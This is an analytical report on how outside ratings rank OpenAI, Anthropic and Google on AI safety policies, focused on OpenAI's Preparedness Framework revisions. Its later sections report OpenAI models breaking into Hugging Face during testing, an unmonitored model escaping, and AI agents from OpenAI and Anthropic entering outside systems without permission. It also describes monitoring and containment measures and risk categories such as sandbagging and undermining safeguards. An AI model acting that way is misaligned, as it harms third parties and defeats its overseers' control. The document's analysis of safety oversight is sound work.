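OpenAI ranked first in a study of how fully AI companies had kept their 2023 promises to the White House. It ranked below both Anthropic and Google in a 2023 review of safety policies and in the latest edition of a corporate transparency index. None of these studies graded the Preparedness Framework. The study that ranked OpenAI first warrants the closest scrutiny because Anthropic leads all three of the larger ratings.

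| What researchers scored | Date of the evidence | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety policies, against UK government advice | October 2023 | 74% | 82% | 75% |
| Commitments to the White House | Up to December 2024 | 83% | 80% | 77% |
| Transparency about flagship models | 2025 | 35% | 46% | 41% |

The first row covers Google DeepMind, while the other two cover Google as a whole.

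### Safety policies before the Bletchley summit

In October 2023, days before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government published 42 practices it thought leading AI companies should follow. Six companies released their safety policies the same day, at the government's request. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the policies with the practices in a rapid review for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. A group of 15 researchers gave each company 2 points for a practice it met, 1 for a practice it might have met and 0 for one it did not meet. Stein-Perlman, who later created AI Lab Watch, was a co-author, so the review's ratings and AI Lab Watch's are not fully independent.

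Out of 84 possible points, Anthropic scored 69 (82%), Google DeepMind 63 (75%) and OpenAI 62 (74%). If the researchers had changed one of OpenAI's "fails" ratings to a "maybe", OpenAI would have tied with Google DeepMind.

OpenAI lost most of its points on "responsible capability scaling", the government's term for what a safety framework does. OpenAI had announced a team to write such a policy but had not published one or said whether it would include risk thresholds, extra protections at each threshold or preparations for a pause. Google DeepMind lost points for the same reason, and Anthropic did well because it was the only one of the six with a published policy. The reviewers also thought OpenAI's security was slightly weaker than other companies', but called its safety research excellent.

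A published framework could have made a large difference to OpenAI's score. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that the government's advice on capability scaling contained seven practices, so that category was worth up to 14 points. OpenAI trailed Anthropic by seven points. It published the first version of its Preparedness Framework less than two months later.

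Some of the other differences had little to do with safety. Anthropic lost most of its points on the data it used for training, apparently because it thought the government was asking only about users' data. Microsoft only referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy on capability scaling, but still finished a point ahead of OpenAI. The review is therefore a fair record of which companies had a framework in October 2023, but not evidence about the quality of the framework OpenAI later wrote.

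### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and four other companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies signed later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They gave a company a point when they found enough evidence in its own published documents. Scores among the seven original signatories ran from 37% for Inflection to 83% for OpenAI, and the average for all 16 companies was 53%.

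The table shows the points behind the three companies' scores. Red-teaming means attacking or probing a model to find its flaws.

| Commitment | Points available | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Securing model weights | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
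| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Public reporting on models | 7 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 30 | 25 | 24 | 23 |

OpenAI beat Anthropic by one point. It earned three points that Anthropic did not, two for supporting research on problems such as climate change and cancer and for supporting education and training, and one for work on privacy. Anthropic made up two points by reporting its model's limitations and suitable uses, which OpenAI did not do.

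OpenAI ranks first only because of the commitment on society's greatest challenges, which is unrelated to preventing severe harm. Without it, Anthropic would have scored 89%, OpenAI 85% and Google 78%. OpenAI and Anthropic each score 11 points out of 12 on the first four commitments in the table, which are the closest to the concerns of a safety framework, while Google scores 7.

One feature of the scoring favoured Anthropic. Companies that don't make audio or image models got full points for marking such content, and Anthropic's flagship model produces only text. Without those four points, Anthropic's score would fall to 77%, level with Google's.

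OpenAI scored higher than Google on the first four commitments partly because it red-teamed its models for every kind of risk listed in the commitments, including biological weapons and self-replication. Only Anthropic did the same, and the two were also the only companies to get credit for sharing information with the government, because both had signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. Google did neither, and it also missed points on rewarding people who report flaws and on describing how it secures model weights.

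Security was the weakest area across the industry. OpenAI got two of the three points, one for describing a secure environment for its research and one for describing limits on who can access the weights. It missed the third because it had not described a programme for detecting insider threats. Anthropic had such a programme but did not get the point for limiting access. Google got its only point for limiting access.

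Wang and colleagues give the average score for weight security as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The difference comes from Palantir's score, which is 0% in the text and 100% in the table of results. It does not affect the scores for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

These security scores measure what companies disclose, so Google's one point out of three probably understates its real security. Readers of AI Lab Watch thought that scorecard understated it too. OpenAI does better here than on SaferAI's criterion for security targets because Wang and colleagues give credit for describing a measure, even if the company doesn't say which attackers it should stop.

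A one-point lead is also smaller than the uncertainty in the scoring. Two researchers separately scored every indicator and initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, or about seven per company, which the whole team then settled by discussion. Many commitments, such as the one to "protect children", were vague, so another team could easily have put Anthropic first.

The researchers also gave a company credit for a step towards a commitment even if its other actions undermined that commitment. They ignored press reports and leaks. OpenAI's 83% therefore means it had published evidence of action on 25 of 30 points, which is a weaker claim than having kept 83% of its promises.

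The White House did not ask companies to write a safety framework. Wang and colleagues used frameworks as one of many sources of evidence, along with blog posts, technical reports and product policies. They stopped collecting evidence in December 2024, so their ranking covers OpenAI's public record before the second version of its Preparedness Framework.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

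OpenAI does much worse in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which two of the same researchers, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, help run. Since 2023, the Stanford-led index has scored companies that make foundation models (large, general-purpose models that people can adapt to many uses) on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what each company discloses. The scoring method is close to that of the White House study, so OpenAI's fall from first to third of the three companies has more to do with the questions and the date than with the scoring method.

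*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of the index, scored 13 companies. Its indicators cover the resources that went into a model, such as data and computing power (34 points), the model itself (30) and how people use it (36). It scored each company on its flagship model as of May 2025, which was o3 for OpenAI, Claude 4 for Anthropic and Gemini 2.5 for Google.

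| Edition | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Average of all companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Between 47 and 54 | Near the average | Near the average | 37 |
| May 2024 | 49 | 51 | 47 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 35 | 46 | 41 | 41 |

The 2025 scores for the three companies come from Aigazine's *IBM hits 95 on AI transparency index while industry average drops*. Aigazine is an obscure outlet, but the scores it lists, with xAI's 14 included, match the official average exactly. The 2024 scores follow from the drops Wan and colleagues report, which were 14 points for OpenAI, 6 for Google and 5 for Anthropic. For 2023, they place OpenAI in the top four, whose scores ranged from 47 to 54 according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

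OpenAI has gone from first of the three companies to last. Among the six companies in all three editions, it was second in 2023 and fifth in 2025, while Anthropic rose to second. The scores are poor evidence that OpenAI became more secretive, because the researchers rewrote the index for 2025, keeping only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged and making several of the others stricter. The change in ranking is better evidence, since all the companies faced the same new indicators, but a company could still fall behind because those indicators covered its weak points.

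The 2024 scores were also high because the researchers asked companies to submit reports that year, and companies used them to publish information they had not released before. All three companies took part. In 2025, OpenAI and Google submitted reports again, but Anthropic did not, so the researchers collected its public information themselves with help from an AI agent. Companies that write their own reports tend to score considerably higher, which makes Anthropic's lead more impressive.

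Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is unusually clear. Wan and colleagues found only two indicators on which OpenAI disclosed enough and Anthropic did not, one about rewards for finding flaws in AI systems and the other about how long the company keeps users' data. Given the total scores, Anthropic must have disclosed enough on 13 indicators where OpenAI did not.

Neither company got more than 3 of the 34 points for the resources behind its model, so at least 8 points of Anthropic's 11-point lead must come from information about the model and its use. OpenAI and Google both got no points for basic facts such as the model's size and architecture, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

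Google's 6-point lead over OpenAI is less secure. Before publication, the researchers sent each company its initial scores and let it correct or add to the record. These responses raised scores by almost 10 points on average, so a company's final rank depends partly on how much effort its staff put into replying.

Little of this concerns the Preparedness Framework. Only 14 of the 100 indicators are about risks, safeguards, risk thresholds or accountability, and most of those are about a particular model. A company gets one point for disclosing its risk thresholds, whatever their level. Other indicators cover matters outside any safety framework, such as data workers' pay and the water used in training. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose none of the main environmental figures.

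The index is more useful as a measure of how much outsiders can check, since they can judge whether a company followed its framework only from what it publishes. In 2025, Wan and colleagues found that companies often reported safety tests without enough detail for anyone to repeat them. OpenAI's low score is a reason to be cautious about its own account of how it applies its framework, though Anthropic's 46 is not reassuring either.

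### The Seoul commitments

Companies that signed the commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. They also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to explain what they would do if a model reached them. They committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below a threshold.

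OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all kept the promise to publish a framework, and all three appear in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists published policies without grading them. Eight of the twenty eventual signatories had still not published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Having a published framework therefore separates the three companies from much of the industry, but not from one another. All three had published their first frameworks before the UK government announced the commitments, so the promise did not prompt those frameworks.

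The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the policies in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B−, and six of the sixteen companies got an F. The February 2025 announcement doesn't give grades for OpenAI or Google, but at best they tied with Anthropic. The Midas Project credited all three with covering serious dangers, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers. It also found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete across the industry, and named OpenAI as an example.

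This result is the closest in this section to a verdict on OpenAI's framework, but it applies to the beta version, which OpenAI has since replaced.

A single grade also combines questions that may have different answers. A company might have strict thresholds, for example, but give nobody the authority to enforce them. Alaga and colleagues at GovAI proposed separate grades for whether a framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders can check. Their paper contains only sample grades for imaginary frameworks, so it doesn't rank the three companies.

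The Seoul promise about stopping is the hardest to grade. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework said its adoption of some protections might depend on other companies adopting similar ones, and OpenAI's current framework has a clause about competitors. The Seoul promise makes no exception for what competitors do, so a strict grader could conclude that both companies published a framework on time without fully committing to what they had promised.

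*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) examines how much OpenAI's current framework obliges the company to do, distinguishing between what the framework requests and what it demands. The paper finds that the framework requests tests for three kinds of risk but demands none. The chief executive can decide whether the tests happen, who carries them out and with what resources. The board's Safety and Security Committee is supposed to hold the chief executive to account, but the paper classes that as a request too.

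The point about the chief executive's discretion is specific to OpenAI and similar to the complaint that its leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group. The broader argument, that a policy document cannot force a company to do anything, also applies to the voluntary frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It is a reason to want outside enforcement, but not to rank OpenAI's framework below the other two.

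## Whether OpenAI's April 2025 revision changed its standing

OpenAI rose in two ratings in July 2025, three months after it replaced the beta version of its Preparedness Framework with version 2. The new document probably explains little of that rise. Both raters had changed their methods since 2024, and no rater appears to have scored the two versions by the same method. A rough rescoring on SaferAI's criteria suggests that OpenAI would have beaten Google DeepMind with either version, and might have ranked first if it had kept the promises it dropped in 2025.

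### What OpenAI changed

In December 2023, OpenAI published a beta framework that covered four kinds of risk, each with four levels (OpenAI, 2023). The table compares it with version 2 and shows how a rater who values specific, binding promises would probably judge each change.

| Subject | Beta (December 2023) | Version 2 (April 2025) | Likely effect on a rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks with thresholds | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical; AI self-improvement | Penalty |
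| Choosing which risks to cover | A continuous search for unknown risks | Five published criteria and five "research categories" | Reward for the criteria, penalty for ending the search |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High and Critical | Almost none |
| Condition for release | Remaining risk is "medium" or lower | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Mixed |
| Internal reports | A scorecard and monthly reports | Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports | Reward |
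| Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | Advises leaders, who can act without it | The same, with clearer duties | Small reward |
| Competitors | No provision | OpenAI may relax safeguards if a rival lacks them | Penalty |
| Frequency of testing | Includes a test whenever effective compute more than doubles | No schedule | Penalty |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results and safeguards | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a model warrants it and testers are available | Penalty |
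| Safety drills | At least once a year, as a recommended minimum | A lower priority | Penalty |

The press noticed the removal of persuasion first, and Goldman and Kahn (2025) put it in the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. In the beta framework, a model reached the critical level for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own natural interest. OpenAI explained in version 2 that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. It said it would instead rely on usage rules, such as a ban on political campaigning with its products, and on investigating influence operations.

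That explanation suits ordinary propaganda better than it suits the critical level. In 2023, OpenAI described a model at that level as a powerful weapon for controlling countries and extracting secrets. Usage rules and later investigations would come too late for a danger of that size, so there is still a good case for testing for it before release.

OpenAI also split up the model autonomy category. AI self-improvement became a tracked category with thresholds, while long-range autonomy and the ability to survive and replicate became research categories, which have none. The other research categories are sandbagging, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats. Under the beta, a model that could copy itself out of OpenAI's systems, or survive and replicate on its own, would have reached the critical level, and OpenAI could have continued developing it only with enough mitigations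 to bring the risk back down. In version 2, OpenAI's listed response to a model that can replicate is to make replication a tracked category.

The research categories do have some effect. If a model is High or Critical in any tracked category and has long-range autonomy, OpenAI lists a report on safeguards against misalignment as a potential response. But raters can easily give the research categories too much credit. Stelling and colleagues praised OpenAI for dividing autonomy risks into subcategories, although this removed the thresholds from several of them.

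### The new test for safeguards

Removing the low and medium levels had little practical effect, since OpenAI says it had not used them. The change in how it judges safeguards mattered more.

Under the beta version, OpenAI planned to run the same tests on a model with and without its safeguards, and could release the model if the result with safeguards was medium or lower. In version 2, OpenAI called this approach flawed because a model that refuses every question in a test would do well on it, even if a determined user could easily get around the refusals. OpenAI now lists the ways a model could cause severe harm, matches each one to safeguards, and sets a level of effectiveness for each safeguard. The results go into a Safeguards Report, which also describes the remaining risk and any limits of the evidence.

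This is a better way to test safeguards, and it resembles the key control indicators that SaferAI looks for. But the beta gave outsiders a clearer idea of how much risk could remain, because it defined "medium" for each kind of risk. In cybersecurity, for example, "medium" meant that a model made skilled attackers substantially more productive at key tasks, such as by more than halving the time they took. The revision doesn't define "sufficiently minimize" in this way. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the requirements behind that phrase as stronger, but they are stronger only in that OpenAI must gather more evidence. OpenAI also has more freedom to decide when that evidence is good enough.

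Version 2 is also less permissive than it may look. It allows the release of High models, while the beta limited release to models with medium risk or lower, but the beta's limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. Under the beta, OpenAI could already release a model with dangerous abilities if it protected the model well enough, for example by limiting access to trusted parties.

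OpenAI made the critical threshold easier to reach in cybersecurity and harder to reach in biology. In cybersecurity, one route to the critical level used to require working attacks on previously unknown flaws "across all software projects". Version 2 requires them only in many well-protected critical systems. In biology, OpenAI removed a route to the critical level that covered models able to help anyone at all create a known threat. Either change would hardly affect SaferAI's scores, because SaferAI checks whether a company has defined its thresholds, not whether they are set at the right level. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index are free to consider the level too.

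### What stayed the same, and what the change log left out

The clause that lets OpenAI's leaders decide without the SAG was already in the beta, in almost the same words. The Future of Life Institute's main recommendation to OpenAI, a binding veto for the SAG, therefore addresses a weakness that the revision left in place. In version 2, OpenAI did give the SAG more specific work, which is to approve the descriptions of how each risk could lead to harm, decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and judge whether the safeguards are sufficient.

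The revision made the board's role slightly less automatic. In the 2023 beta, OpenAI said that the board would receive relevant documents without having to ask, and that leaders would consult it when appointing members of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Neither promise appears in version 2, although the board can still ask for reports and reverse decisions. The beta also assigned a dedicated Preparedness team to run tests and send monthly reports to the SAG, company leaders and the board, but version 2 has no equivalent passage.

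OpenAI published a log of twelve changes with version 2. The log includes the lower priority for safety drills, with OpenAI's explanation that it would rely on continuous red-teaming instead. It omits three of the changes most likely to lose points: the end of the search for unknown risks, the removal of the compute trigger for testing, and the weaker promise on outside audits. OpenAI introduced the log as a list of key changes, so it did not claim to cover everything. But Stelling and colleagues argue that outsiders need change logs and reasons to tell a sensible adaptation from a weaker commitment, and a reader who relied on this log would have missed those three changes.

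### The competitor clause

Version 2 introduced a section called "Marginal risk", which lets OpenAI lower its safeguards in response to a competitor. It applies when another developer creates or releases a system with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires for that kind of risk, on three conditions:

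- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and shares information to support that claim.

The argument for the clause is that safeguards prevent less harm when the same dangerous help is available elsewhere. If anyone can use a rival's unprotected model to plan a cyberattack, blocking the same request on OpenAI's model may inconvenience legitimate users without stopping many attackers.

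The weakness in this argument is that the clause sets no fixed minimum for safeguards. OpenAI's safeguards must be stronger than the competitor's, so if the competitor's get worse, OpenAI's minimum falls too. A second poorly protected model can also add to the risk from the first, because it might be more capable, cheaper or easier to use. The first condition should cover these cases, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

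Competitors can also influence OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When the SAG decides whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors. OpenAI does not attach the three conditions to that assessment, so it could accept weaker safeguards because of a competitor without announcing it. A rater who reads only the "Marginal risk" section would miss this.

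Raters marked OpenAI down for the clause, but it does little to distinguish OpenAI from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose 2025 frameworks had similar provisions.

### Did the revision raise OpenAI's rank?

The case that the revision improved OpenAI's standing is that its ratings rose soon afterward. In July 2025, SaferAI placed OpenAI ahead of Google DeepMind for the first time, and OpenAI's grade on the AI Safety Index rose from D+ to C.

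A simpler explanation for OpenAI overtaking Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings is that Google DeepMind's score fell to 20% when SaferAI began to count only frameworks. OpenAI's 2024 score was an estimated 14% to 28%, and if it had stayed anywhere in the upper half of that range, OpenAI would have moved ahead without raising its score.

The index's grades are also weak evidence. The institute changed its indicators and evidence between the two editions, and all three companies' grades rose. Anthropic and Google DeepMind each rose one step, which could reflect a more generous panel or more favourable indicators. OpenAI rose two steps, and the revised framework may have contributed to the extra one, but it cannot plausibly account for the whole rise. OpenAI's earlier grade, a D+, covers scores below 1.7, and it scored 2.10 in July 2025, so it gained more than 0.4 points. If frameworks counted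 for a sixth of the score in both editions, the framework grade would have had to rise by more than 2.4 points to produce that gain alone, more than the distance from an F to a C+.

AI Lab Watch instead moved OpenAI below Google DeepMind, but its rewritten scorecard had no category for safety frameworks. Like the two rises, this fall is therefore little evidence of how the revision affected OpenAI's standing.

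Nobody seems to have scored both versions on the same criteria, which would settle the question. SaferAI's two 2025 editions both covered version 2. The Midas Project graded the beta in February 2025 but does not appear to have graded version 2 since. Stein-Perlman preferred the new document but did not score either one. He pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the new version kept the basic mechanism, in which High and Critical thresholds trigger responses, and that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical models.

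### Scoring the beta on SaferAI's criteria

SaferAI publishes enough of its scores and weights for a rough version of the missing comparison between the beta and version 2. The table covers six criteria on which the two documents clearly differ. The version 2 scores are SaferAI's from December 2025, and the beta scores are estimates based on how Stelling and colleagues treated similar wording elsewhere.

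| Criterion | Beta (estimate) | Version 2 | Effect of the revision on OpenAI's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining excluded risks | 10% | 50% | +2.0 points |
| Board risk committee | 25% | 90% | +1.6 |
| Evidence for assurance processes | 10% | 50% | +0.6 |
| Outside audit | 50–75% | 50% | 0 to −0.6 |
| Frequency of evaluations | 50–75% | 0% | −0.6 to −0.9 |
| Finding unknown risks | 25–50% | 0% | −1.3 to −2.5 |
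| Total | | | About 0 to +2.4 |

The clearest contrast is on unknown risks. SaferAI gives all twelve companies between 0% and 10% for finding new kinds of risk, and Stelling and colleagues write that none describes an explicit intention to discover them. OpenAI had described that intention in its 2023 beta. It called its list of risks "almost certainly not exhaustive", promised to keep looking for others, and made the Preparedness team responsible for proposing additions. It did not explain how the team would search, so the beta would not deserve full marks, but even a score of 25% would have beaten every current framework on this point. SaferAI's published scores imply that the topic is worth about 5% of the total.

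The beta was also stronger on how often to test. OpenAI promised to run evaluations before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. That compute trigger was stricter than the one in Anthropic's RSP 2.2, which SaferAI gives full marks. But the beta set no limit on the time between evaluations, so it would probably have scored lower than Anthropic, though well above OpenAI's current 0%.

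Version 2 gained most from its five criteria for choosing which risks to track. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In the beta, OpenAI said only that it had looked for the smallest set of warning signs that would cover any catastrophe it could reasonably imagine. The gain for the board committee is a little less impressive because the beta already let the board overrule the company's leaders, but SaferAI gives much more credit for a dedicated committee.

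The estimated total depends heavily on how SaferAI interprets a few passages. In July 2025 it gave version 2 lower scores for explaining excluded risks and for covering known ones. Using those scores would lower the total in the table by about 3 points. The beta covered all four areas that SaferAI looks for, including manipulation, so it would probably have scored 75% for coverage. With the July scores, the revision would probably have lowered OpenAI's results on these criteria in the same edition in which OpenAI moved ahead of Google DeepMind.

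The six criteria don't cover some of version 2's improvements in risk analysis and risk treatment, such as its targets for safeguards against misuse and its account of how testers draw out a model's abilities. If the beta had earned only half of version 2's points on those two dimensions, OpenAI's total would be about 8 points lower. The estimated changes to risk identification and governance could lower it by at most another 2.4, leaving the beta with about 22%, still slightly above Google DeepMind's 20%. The estimates are too rough to rule out a lower score, but OpenAI would probably have ranked second among the three companies without the revision.

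If OpenAI had kept the search for unknown risks and the compute trigger while making all its other changes, it would have scored roughly 2 to 3 points more in December 2025, enough to take first place from Anthropic, which led by 1 point. Neither promise conflicts with version 2, so OpenAI could restore both without giving up the parts of the revision that raters liked.

### How rivals' revisions move OpenAI

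A company's rank can also change when its own framework stays the same. Between December 2025 and July 2026, OpenAI's framework went from a three-way tie to second place on the AI Safety Index only because its rivals' grades changed.

A few words can affect a framework's score. Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision removed the names of its three internal councils, which lowered its overall score by about 1.0 point for oversight outside the board and 0.6 for its advisory committee. The overall score nevertheless stayed at 20%, so it must have gained a similar amount elsewhere. Some of that gain may have come from coverage of risks, as Stelling and colleagues credit version 3.0 with covering all four of SaferAI's areas and breaking down the danger of losing control of a model in more detail. Some may also have come from changes SaferAI made to its own scoring between the two editions. The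 revision did not alter the order, because OpenAI was already 13 points ahead.

Anthropic's third version could have a larger effect on OpenAI's position, since the two companies' scores are close. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. If SaferAI cut Anthropic's score for pause commitments to 10%, the same as Google DeepMind's, its overall score would fall by 1.3 points, which could put OpenAI first by a fraction of a point.

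On the AI Safety Index, Anthropic's framework grade rose after the same change. SaferAI credits each promise separately, so its ratings would reflect the loss more directly. The same revision by Anthropic could leave OpenAI further behind or move it into the lead, depending on the rater.

### OpenAI's later changes

Version 2 requires OpenAI to review the framework at least once a year, but not to change it. The first new document was the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements. In some ways it covers more than the Preparedness Framework:

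- **Risks:** OpenAI brings back harmful manipulation and adds loss of control as a category of its own.
- **Severity:** it covers risks that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm sets a much higher bar.
- **Probability:** OpenAI says it estimates both the probability and the severity of harm for three of the four kinds of risk.
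- **Updates:** OpenAI promises to publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days of any material update.

Manipulation has returned to the framework, but OpenAI treats it less fully than the other risks. It defines three capability tiers for each of the others but none for manipulation, which it calls exploratory and expects to handle mainly by monitoring models after release. The top two biological and cyber tiers closely follow the existing High and Critical thresholds. OpenAI also does not publish its probability estimates or say what probability it would accept, so the document still lacks a complete risk tolerance.

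OpenAI announced a revision of the Preparedness Framework itself on 18 August 2026, after its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing and early evidence suggested that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework, and that it intended to involve outside organisations. It had already introduced several new measures:

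- **Monitoring:** detectors check a model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces, and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators.
- **Response:** if an alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. Otherwise OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
- **Isolation:** OpenAI requires stronger barriers between the internet and any work that runs code written by a model.
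- **Alignment:** OpenAI applies its main techniques for making models behave as intended across more stages of training.

The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. The article also said the new monitoring takes a fifth of "the machine". OpenAI gave a narrower figure, roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models.

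The Next Web and Axios both wrote that most of the existing framework dated from 2023. That is fair for the SAG's powers, the structure of thresholds and responses, and much of the wording on critical cyber capabilities, but it understates the changes to the list of risks, the tests for safeguards and the treatment of competitors. The Next Web also reported that OpenAI had dissolved its preparedness team in July 2026. The beta had depended on that team for its tests and monthly reports, but version 2 assigned it no specific duties.

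Many of the August measures are the kind of commitment SaferAI rewards. The 30-minute limit, for example, is specific enough for an auditor to check. But OpenAI announced them in a blog post, and since 2025 SaferAI has given no credit for promises made outside a company's framework, so OpenAI would have to write them into the next version for them to count.

The revision also came before OpenAI had specified safeguards for models at the Critical level. In version 2, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, and that it would halt development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, described its safeguards in a post, and judged them sufficient for release under the existing framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days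 later.

OpenAI can reasonably argue that it specified Astra's safeguards before releasing the model, and it had said it expected an update but had not promised one. But it had published no general Critical standard that outsiders could use to judge those safeguards. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its post did not say what rate a Critical model needed to reach. Without a published target, a rater can tell that Astra improved on Sol but not whether it refused enough requests to pass.

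In November 2026 OpenAI outlined a three-stage approach of containing models during research, testing and monitoring them during internal use, and protecting against misuse and misalignment after release. This follows the direction it announced in August, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version of the Preparedness Framework by November.

No known rating covers the changes OpenAI made from August onwards. The AI Safety Index's July 2026 edition used evidence up to 3 June, six days after the Frontier Governance Framework came out, so its reviewers could have considered that document but not the new monitoring or the Astra decision. SaferAI last updated its ratings in July, and AI Lab Watch had stopped the previous year. The next edition of the index could be the first to cover the August measures, but SaferAI would need a new version of the framework to score.

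## Why the ratings disagree and how well they track conduct

Anthropic ranks first in four of the five ratings below, while OpenAI's rank depends on what the rater scores. A high score is a poor guide to behaviour. In 2026, AI agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic, which carry out long tasks without a person directing each step, reportedly got into outside computer systems without permission.

### How the orders compare

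| Rating and date | What it mainly scores | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, December 2025 | Text of safety frameworks | Anthropic (34%) | OpenAI (33%) | Google DeepMind (20%) |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Safety practice as a whole | Anthropic (2.66) | OpenAI (2.28) | Google DeepMind (2.01) |
| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Testing, research and safeguards | Anthropic (27%) | Google DeepMind (21%) | OpenAI (17%) |
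| Foundation Model Transparency Index, December 2025 | Disclosure about flagship models | Anthropic (46) | Google (41) | OpenAI (35) |
| White House study, evidence to December 2024 | Published evidence of keeping the 2023 promises | OpenAI (83%) | Anthropic (80%) | Google (77%) |

Google ranks above OpenAI in the two ratings that give the most credit for research or disclosure. On AI Lab Watch, published safety research supplied most of Google DeepMind's lead. The AI Safety Index counts research only within its existential safety domain, so research raises Google DeepMind's score less there. OpenAI's first place in the White House study came from promises about problems such as climate change, which the other ratings leave out.

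Meta's scores show how far a company's practice can differ from its promises. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind in both of its 2025 editions, by 21% to 20% in the later one. In July 2025, AI Lab Watch (2025) gave Google DeepMind 21% and Meta 5%. Nearly half of that gap comes from risk assessment, where Google DeepMind scored 29% for its tests of dangerous capabilities and Meta scored 1%. Another quarter comes from safety research. Meta's framework was about as good as Google DeepMind's on SaferAI's criteria, but Stein-Perlman found almost no published testing to go with it. A regulator needs a score like SaferAI's to learn what a company has promised and one like AI Lab Watch's to learn whether the company tests its models.

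Raters can also disagree about the same documents. In July 2025, the AI Safety Index's framework grades closely followed SaferAI's scores. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, reported a C for Anthropic and OpenAI and a D+ for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. By December, the index's panel had raised Google DeepMind to a C+, level with Anthropic and OpenAI, while Meta and xAI still had a D+. SaferAI scored Google DeepMind at 20% both times. Google DeepMind had published a new framework in September, and the panel apparently thought much more of it than SaferAI did. In December, OpenAI therefore led Google DeepMind by 13 points on SaferAI's rating but was level with it on the index.

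### Shared evidence and conflicts of interest

SaferAI and the AI Safety Index now rank the three companies in the same order, but the two ratings are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for the index's frameworks domain and draws on evidence from SaferAI's team, though the index's own reviewers do all the scoring. If SaferAI overlooked a passage in Google DeepMind's framework, those reviewers could easily miss it too. For technical safety research, the institute starts with AI Lab Watch's list and adds newer work and companies that the list left out.

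This overlap affects only part of the index. Frameworks are one of six domains, and technical research is one of four indicators in another. If reviewers weighted the indicators equally, about a fifth of the overall score would draw on the other two raters' work. Without the frameworks domain, the July 2026 letter grades would still put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI by a total of 2.3 points across the other five domains, and OpenAI ahead of Google DeepMind by 0.6. That 0.6 comes from one-step grade differences in two domains, so Anthropic's first place is much more secure than OpenAI's second.

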